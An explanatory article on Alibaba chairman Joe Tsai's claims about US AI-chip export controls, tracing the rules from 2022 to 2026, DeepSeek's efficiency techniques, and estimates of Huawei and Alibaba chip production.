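# Joe Tsai on US chip export controls and the US–China AI race

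## Who is Joe Tsai, and what had the United States restricted?

Joe Tsai is co-founder and chairman of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, and often speaks about US–China competition in artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that American limits on chip sales push Chinese companies to get more out of the computing power they have and to build their own chips. He also argues that success in AI depends on how widely people use it, rather than on who has the strongest model. The limits, known as export controls, forbid some sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, and require a licence for others. The US government introduced them in roughly their present form in October 2022 and has rewritten them repeatedly since, at one point blocking a chip and then allowing it again about four months later.

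Tsai was born in Taipei in 1964, went to boarding school in the United States at 13 and earned two degrees at Yale, the second in law. He practised tax law in New York, then moved to Hong Kong to manage private equity investments for a Swedish firm, Investor AB. In 1999 he met Jack Ma, who wanted to build an online marketplace for importers and exporters, and soon quit to join Ma's founding team. Tsai built Alibaba's legal and financial structure and became chairman in 2023. He is Alibaba's largest individual shareholder after Ma. According to Fortune's short profile *Joe Tsai*, he also chairs the board of the *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2015. The paper regularly covers both Alibaba and the chip rules.

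### Alibaba's interests

The controls affect several parts of Alibaba's business. The company buys AI chips in large numbers and rents out the computing power through its cloud division. It needs the same chips to build Qwen, its own family of AI models. Its design unit, T-Head, also makes a competing line of AI chips called Zhenwu.

Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue for July to September 2026 was 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion), up 53% on the year before and more than a fifth of the group's total (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Capital spending rose 60% in the same quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, attributed the increase to building AI infrastructure. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

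A tighter rule therefore costs Alibaba money as a buyer, because it has less computing power to rent out and to build the next Qwen. The same rule keeps the strongest foreign competitor out of T-Head's home market, and Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange soon. Alibaba therefore stands to gain if investors believe Tsai's claim that the controls strengthen Chinese chipmaking. The claim may still be right, but it needs support from people with no financial stake in T-Head.

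### What the chips do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip originally designed to draw video-game images. It does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, which is what AI models need. The American company Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use, and its main American rival is AMD.

Developers use GPUs for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. For a large model, thousands of GPUs share this work for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes little computation, but the total grows with the number of users, and the limit is often how fast a chip can read from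 its memory. A chip can be mediocre for training but good for inference, and US officials have at times allowed exports of such chips while blocking chips that were better overall.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Alibaba releases many Qwen models this way. Tsai and much of the press call them "open source".

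### From companies to chips: 2022 to 2024

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted exports to particular companies. The first Trump administration put the telecoms maker Huawei, among others, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers may not sell listed goods to without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the later shift from targeting individual firms to targeting a technology and a whole country.

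On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, imposed licence requirements on exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making advanced chips. It cited China's military modernisation and surveillance. The rule blocked exports of Nvidia's two leading GPUs at the time, the A100 and the H100.

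One of the rule's criteria was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay below that threshold, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second or less, but they kept considerable computing ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

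The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which came out in October 2023, a year after the first, and took effect that November. It controlled chips based on their total processing performance (calculations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used) and on that performance per unit area of silicon. Slower links no longer exempted a chip, so the A800 and H800 fell under control. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, afterwards warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut-off in this way again, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The rule also covered more countries and applied a presumption of denial to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, meaning that officials start from the assumption that they will refuse the licence.

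An early version of Tsai's argument appears in the public comments on the 2022 rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap that American suppliers left. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and would keep the controls as narrow as it could. Some commenters also wanted a longer delay before such rules take effect. The bureau partly agreed and allowed 30 days for most of the new provisions, but said that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the restricted equipment.

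In 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These measures were meant to limit China's chip production more than its chip purchases.

### Nvidia's H20: blocked, then readmitted

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20, which stayed under the 2023 thresholds. It was an H100 with fewer processing cores and fast memory, so it was weaker for training but well suited to inference. Nvidia sold it in large quantities.

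On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the change, a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplier commitments it no longer needed. Three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* notes, the administration promised to approve licences after all. In August it approved them for the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds.

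Sales did not recover, and Nvidia later reported only about $60 million of H20 revenue under the new licences. By then Beijing had raised security concerns about the chip. It also effectively blacklisted another Nvidia product made for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. From mid-2025, Washington and Beijing were both limiting what Alibaba could buy, which makes it harder to attribute Chinese shortages to American policy alone.

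### The opening to the H200

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip and much stronger than the H20, in return for a 25% payment to the government. US law bars fees on export licences, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the administration worked around both bans by requiring the chips, which are made in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing, and charging an import tariff when they arrive. The legality of this is debatable, but few parties have both the standing and the motive to sue.

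The licensing half of the arrangement took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

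- sales will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to US customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked the chips, if only by sampling each batch.

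Military uses and users stay off limits.

Approvals came quickly, but deliveries were much slower. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for its rival Tencent (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Alibaba and Tencent are both on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some approved buyers only after their licences had cleared. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*,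 2026). By 19 November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, Chan reported. The licence totals are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies gained.

### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could also use the best Nvidia chips without bringing them into China, by renting computing power over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such rentals as part of a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented overseas capacity could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

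On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed an interim rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the two main provisions.

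One restriction now requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The other applies worldwide and requires suppliers to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Reaching that threshold would take more than 570 chips of the H200's class, far fewer than the thousands used in a large training run. Operators cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Alibaba and Tencent said within the week that the rule would affect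 their plans.

The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

### Alibaba's hand in the H200 conditions

Alibaba had tried to influence an earlier set of terms. On 2 December 2026, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath and behind closed doors. According to the committee's account, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published that evening, Teter testified that, around early 2026, Kessler sent him the proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and perhaps also Tencent and Baidu. The companies supplied edits, which Teter combined into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented on a call with several US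 government agencies.

Reuters carried the story the next day. The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, adds that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the requested changes. *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), a summary of the same reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says a department spokesperson replied that the agency routinely discusses proposed licence conditions with individual applicants and that the final conditions were detailed and strict.

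The committee's Republican majority, which wrote the account, overstated the testimony in its heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. Teter said that companies commented on a draft at the seller's invitation, but he did not say that anyone accepted their comments. The committee has not published the edits, so outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba asked for looser terms or only clearer ones. The committee also does not mention Tsai. The episode does show that in early 2026 Alibaba cared enough about buying American chips to comment on the draft conditions, whatever Tsai expected of Chinese chips.

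### Tsai's appearances

Tsai spoke in public throughout these changes. His appearances included:

- April 2024: *In Good Company*, the podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on Alibaba and Chinese AI
- February 2025: World Governments Summit, Dubai, on Alibaba's AI business and its work with Apple
- March 2025: HSBC Global Investment Summit, Hong Kong, on spending on AI data centres
- June 2025: VivaTech, Paris, on Alibaba's technology and its business in Europe
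- Late 2025: University of Hong Kong, on AI in China and the United States
- March 2026 (date of publication): Stanford Graduate School of Business, on building a company at home before expanding abroad

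## Do chip shortages make Chinese AI firms more efficient?

Tsai commented most plainly on the controls in the April 2024 podcast, where he said the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, and that Chinese firms were about two years behind the American leaders in AI. His remark, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, describes harm to Chinese companies rather than a gain in efficiency.

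In his 2025 remarks, Tsai discussed related topics but did not directly address whether chip shortages make Chinese AI firms more efficient. In February, he expected capital to go to companies that lower the cost of training and deploying AI, according to the summary in Thailand4's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI Development* (2025). In Dubai the same month, he said DeepSeek had taught him "the value of open source", as Zhang (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Has Taught Us Value of Open Source*. In Singapore in March, he said the focus should not be solely on computing power, according to Alibaba's (2025) paraphrase. In Paris in June, he used the words "very efficient" about a video system for Olympic broadcasts (China Daily, 2025).

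In a talk at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) on 5 November 2025, Tsai listed China's strengths as its energy infrastructure, cheap data-centre construction and large pool of STEM talent. The list comes from HKU's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth* (2025), which paraphrases the talk and contains nothing on chip controls. None of these 2025 accounts quotes Tsai directly on the American rules.

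Others have made the argument more openly. A commentary from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute argues that a lack of advanced chips forced DeepSeek to optimise, and that American restrictions may have sped up the search for more efficient AI. Lee Kai-fu, chief executive of the Chinese startup 01.AI, said in March 2025 that China was only three months behind in some areas because firms such as DeepSeek had learned to use chips more efficiently, according to The Standard's *Potential bubble in data center buildout warns Alibabas Joe Tsai*.

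### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

Most of the case rests on DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 rule. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 on this kind of work, but its links to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company's engineers dealt with the slower links.

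V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, or about 5.5%, while an ordinary model uses all of them. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. These layers also have one additional expert that processes every token.

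This design saves a great deal of arithmetic, but it adds traffic. The chosen experts usually sit on different chips, so a token's data has to travel to them and back. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. Weak links are therefore a poor explanation for why DeepSeek chose mixture-of-experts. They do explain much of the engineering that DeepSeek then had to add:

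- **Routing.** Each server holds eight chips, and the links inside a server were about 3.2 times as fast as the network between servers. The router may therefore use experts on no more than four servers per token. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each server and then spreads over the faster internal links.
- **Communication code.** DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code for moving data and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run it.
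- **Scheduling.** A method called DualPipe interleaves two streams of work, so that a chip calculates on one while the other's data is in transit. This hid nearly all of the communication time.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, ties some of these choices directly to the H800's slower links between chips. In training, the team also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each large multiplication across several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. Those exchanges took too long on H800s.

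DeepSeek also did most of the heavy multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed and halves the memory those numbers take up. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil a run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and regularly moved the running totals into 32-bit form. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

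### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's famous cost figure is a simple multiplication. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours, an extension that let the model handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour:

2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of continuous work.

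According to the report, the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek did not rent by the hour. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion. So $5.6 million is a fair figure for one successful run, but people were wrong to compare it with an American company's whole AI budget.

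Amodei also disputed how unusual the saving was. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 arrived up to a year after the American models it was compared with, and he judged it about a factor of two worse. By those estimates, a developer with no shortage of chips could have built V3 for about an eighth of what the American models cost (a factor of 4 × 2). Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he favours tight controls, so the factor of two deserves some suspicion, but the general trend of falling costs is much less controversial.

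### Scarcity or competition?

Tsai's account of how Alibaba caught up with DeepSeek has little to do with US export controls. At VivaTech in Paris in June 2025, he described the company's reaction to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released that January. "Holy cow, how come we have fallen behind? We were doing the same things," TechNode quotes him as saying. Engineering leads then told staff to cancel their Chinese New Year holiday and sleep in the office, and Alibaba released its response within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough*. Tsai spoke as if that response were the Qwen series itself, though Qwen models had existed since 2023. He told the story to show how competitive Chinese technology companies are.

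This story counts against the scarcity argument. Alibaba worked under the same American rules as DeepSeek and, by Tsai's account, was doing the same things, but it still fell behind. A shortage they shared cannot explain the difference between them. The controls could have worked indirectly, by making DeepSeek efficient and so frightening Alibaba, but the pressure Tsai described came from a domestic rival.

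Tsai gives a similar explanation in the transcript from Stanford GSB (2026). He credits much of Qwen's success to Alibaba's long experience of running software for hundreds of millions of shoppers, which taught its engineers to make 50,000 or 100,000 computers work "like one brain". Alibaba had been developing transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, since 2019, but without enough resources until ChatGPT's release in 2022 "woke" everybody up. Tsai's history of the company does include a case of necessity, when bills from database and storage suppliers would have consumed Alibaba's profits, but that was 17 years ago, long before the chip controls.

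The main techniques began outside China. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 generation for all its customers. DeepSeek's contribution was making them work together at very large scale on chips with poor links. The routing and communication code is the part of that work that most clearly follows from the export controls. But much of that code recovers speed that an H100 would have had anyway, so American labs, which never had this handicap, gain little from copying it.

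The Daily Upside reported that Alibaba's cloud division, then relying on a limited supply of H20s, had developed a pooling system that cut the number of Nvidia GPUs needed to run a group of language models by 82%. In the test, 213 GPUs did the work of 1,192. Cloud companies offer many models that customers rarely use, and each normally ties up chips while it waits for requests. Alibaba's system lets several models share a GPU and switches between them after individual tokens. The shortage gave Alibaba a strong reason to build this, but any cloud company with idle GPUs would save money with such a system. The 82% reduction applies to running a particular mix of models, not to training them.

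### Why efficient firms still want more chips

Amodei's larger objection would hold even if the controls had caused all of these improvements. Companies publish their methods or rivals rediscover them, so a gain in efficiency soon reaches everybody. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective computing power. The method also makes each additional chip more useful, so companies have tended to spend more on training as it becomes cheaper. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

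Chinese developers have mostly agreed that chips matter. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang also thought that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and perhaps double that because they used data less efficiently. If Liang was right, Chinese labs still needed about four times as much computing power as their foreign rivals nearly two years after the first controls, so scarcity had not yet made them as efficient.

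At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Qwen, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking leaders such as OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough at less than 20% over the next three to five years, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026). This was partly because Lin thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. American labs could devote much of theirs to research on next-generation models, while serving customers used up most of Qwen's. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful at the same event and thought it quite likely that a Chinese company would lead the world within that period, but also named chip production as a main bottleneck.

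Lin's point shows how a chip shortage can both help and harm a company. It gives engineers a reason to make known methods use less compute. But finding a new method takes many experiments, most of which fail, and a company cuts these experiments first when customers are waiting for GPUs.

Alibaba's plans also suggest that efficiency is no substitute for size. In September, Chan (2026) reported in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* that the company intends to train a model with five to ten trillion parameters, two to four times Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion. At VivaTech in June 2026, Tsai called Chinese companies "very underinvested" in AI infrastructure. When asked why they did not spend as much as the Americans, he cited limits on capital and cash flow and did not mention chips, according to the machine-made transcript *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026).

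The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a more recent test, at least of what executives expect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the successor to Hunyuan, the company's own AI model, would take longer to train. Ganglani quotes him as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know the effect on Qwen but warned that cloud revenue growth could slow to 30–45%. Tencent expects little trouble running its existing models because it has become so efficient at inference. For training, neither company told investors that better engineering would make up for the lost chips.

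### How much of the gap has closed?

Even so, Chinese models appear to have moved closer to American ones since Tsai spoke of a two-year lag. Less than a year later, Lee put the lag at three months, although only in some areas, and Lee, like Tsai, speaks for a Chinese AI company. American models were still ahead in size in September 2026. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot describes it as the world's largest open model. Chan wrote that Alibaba's much larger planned model would bring the company closer to the most advanced American models.

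Parameter counts are only a rough guide to a model's ability, and Tsai and Lee gave estimates, not test results. Still, if Lee was even roughly right, it is hard to argue that the controls have kept China far from the frontier.

It is much harder to say how much of the catching up came from efficiency, because foreign chips and American models could also have helped to narrow the gap. Over the same years, Chinese companies bought H800s and H20s legally and rented better chips abroad. Some also learned from American models. Asia Times reports that DeepSeek admitted in September 2025 to having "unintentionally" distilled ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which means it trained its own model partly on their output. Distillation saves computing power because another company has already paid for the hardest part of the work.

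### Engineers and electricity

Another explanation, based on the strengths Tsai listed in Hong Kong, is that Chinese firms are efficient because they have many good engineers. Yicai's *China Has Advantages in Energy, Talent, and System in AI Era* cites Georgetown University data showing that China produced about 3.6 million STEM graduates in 2020, more than the next two countries, India (2.6 million) and the United States (0.8 million), combined.

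DeepSeek's staff are better evidence of who can build a frontier model than graduate totals, which are a poor guide. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China. DeepSeek could therefore recruit a world-class team largely from Chinese universities, and chip export controls can't prevent that.

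The United States still had more top AI researchers than China in the best-known count, which the think tank MacroPolo based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, up from 11% three years earlier. Many who moved to America have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. China has gained more by keeping new graduates at home than by luring back established researchers.

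Chinese researchers worry less about skill than about willingness to take risks. Liang said in the 2024 interview that Chinese companies had grown used to applying other people's inventions, and that they lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital. At the Beijing conference, Yao said that Chinese labs quickly adopt a method once someone has proved it, but prefer safer projects to ideas that may fail. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, saw more willingness to take risks among younger entrepreneurs. This caution fits the labs' record so far, which is strongest in making known methods cheaper. A shortage of chips for experiments would tend to reinforce the caution.

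Chinese data centres run on cheap and plentiful power, while American companies can wait years for new capacity, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Asia Times objects that Chinese AI chips are slower and use more electricity than Nvidia's best, and that power is a very small part of what American firms spend on AI. Both accounts can be true. Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies live with the controls by making it affordable to run more of the worse chips, but it also weakens the pressure to be efficient.

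## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

In April 2024, Tsai told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected China to eventually make its own chips. The fund owned almost 2% of Alibaba, according to *Alibaba co-founder and Chair*, Norges Bank Investment Management's page for the interview.

Tsai's fullest documented statement on the controls is the interview in which he also estimated the two-year lag. According to the South China Morning Post, he said the controls "did affect our cloud business and our ability to offer high-end computing services", and called this a problem for the short run and probably the medium run. Five months earlier, Alibaba had cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud division, blaming uncertainty over the expanded controls. Tsai said Chinese companies could meanwhile stock up on chips and look for other suppliers, and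 that they had "multiple options" for inference. He predicted that over the long term "China will develop its own ability to make these high-end GPUs".

Tsai did not say when China would reach the goal, and in the remarks the paper quoted, he did not claim that the controls would help China reach it sooner. China could reach the goal because of the controls or despite them.

### Customers, money and software

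With Nvidia shut out, a Chinese cloud company that needs more chips has to buy local ones, even if they are worse. Chinese chipmakers can then invest knowing that they will have customers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected local companies to dominate even more completely. A high market share is weak evidence of high production, though, because local companies would gain share when Nvidia left even if they made no more chips than before.

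The state also contributes money. In January 2025 Beijing announced an $8.4 billion fund for AI and independent supply chains, according to TechSpot.

Software may matter more in the long run. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. The research group Epoch AI describes how the controls could help Huawei catch up. When AI labs push chips to their limits, they run into faults and bottlenecks, which the chipmaker fixes, and the better product attracts more labs. Nvidia has long benefited from this cycle, and Huawei could start to as the controls push Chinese labs onto its Ascend chips.

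So far the cycle has barely started. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Alibaba has tried to make switching from Nvidia easier. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba's latest chip worked with Nvidia's platform, so developers could adapt their existing code. Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that in July 2026 Alibaba's T-Head released the software for its Zhenwu chips as open source.

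### Tools, yields and memory

Chinese chipmakers already have more demand than they can meet. Their bigger problem is production, which American controls on chipmaking tools and memory make harder.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and the only company that makes them, ASML of the Netherlands, cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay roughly twofold until 2030.

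SMIC's customers can compensate with larger chips, but these have lower yields, meaning that fewer of them work. If flaws fall at random on the silicon, with an average of *D* per unit of area, the share of chips of area *A* that have no flaw is:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 and Ascend 950 of 2026 each combine two pieces of processor silicon, or dies. Huawei shrank each die from 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, and Epoch AI thinks low yields were the likely reason. Smaller dies are more likely to be free of flaws. At an illustrative 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 45% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would have none, compared with 26% of those measuring 665.

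High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another, is currently the tightest limit. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
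|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six would therefore use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

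Processor dies seem to be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough to meet large domestic demand.

Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese chipmakers more customers, but restrictions on tools and memory limit how many they can supply. As long as memory is the bottleneck, extra orders do little to raise output in the short run.

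### How many chips does China make?

Most public estimates cover Huawei, the largest Chinese producer. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI has a similar figure for 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026. By these figures, Huawei's output would roughly triple from 2024 to 2026, which looks like good support for Tsai's prediction.

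But much of the early growth relied on chips made in Taiwan. Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for about 1.45 million chips, more than Huawei's estimated shipments for 2024 and 2025 combined. Those shipments are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do, and shipments after the stockpile runs out will be a much better test.

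Huawei looks weaker when compared with Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia this year, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Huawei's total output would match about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's own output, which would match about 23 million. This comparison is based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

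Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, got a similar result in December 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes one million Huawei chips in 2026 in its middle case and two million in a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI's later estimate is halfway between the two. Its figure for 2025 matches McGuire's aggressive case, which was twice the highest public estimate he had found. Huawei thus seems to have made more chips than McGuire thought likely, but it still did not gain on Nvidia, which was also growing quickly.

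The same will probably be true for some years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output, compared with about 0.5% in 2026. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028. On these figures, China's chip industry could grow very fast and still be far behind. Tsai predicted that China would learn to make high-end GPUs, not that it would make as many as Nvidia.

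### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba's own chips have improved quickly. In August 2025 the company was testing a new inference chip made by a Chinese factory, sources told the Wall Street Journal. TSMC had made an earlier Alibaba processor, before the controls stopped it from supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Insiders said the new chip was not suited to training, TechSpot reported.

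T-Head launched the Zhenwu M890 in May 2026. Jessie Wu (2026) reported in *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* that by September Alibaba was using it commercially on a large scale, in servers that link many chips and can run models with more than two trillion parameters. T-Head said that more than 650 companies had used Zhenwu chips, but we can't tell from that how many chips it has made.

On 22 September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented the Zhenwu V900 as the "most powerful AI chip in China today", according to Chan (2026), in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*. Mass production will not begin until the first quarter of 2027, so Wu was comparing a chip that customers could not yet buy. T-Head says that it:

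- performs three times as well as the M890;
- has 216 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for Nvidia's H200 and 288 for its B300;
- exchanges data with other chips at 1,200 gigabytes per second;
- works in clusters of up to 500,000 chips.

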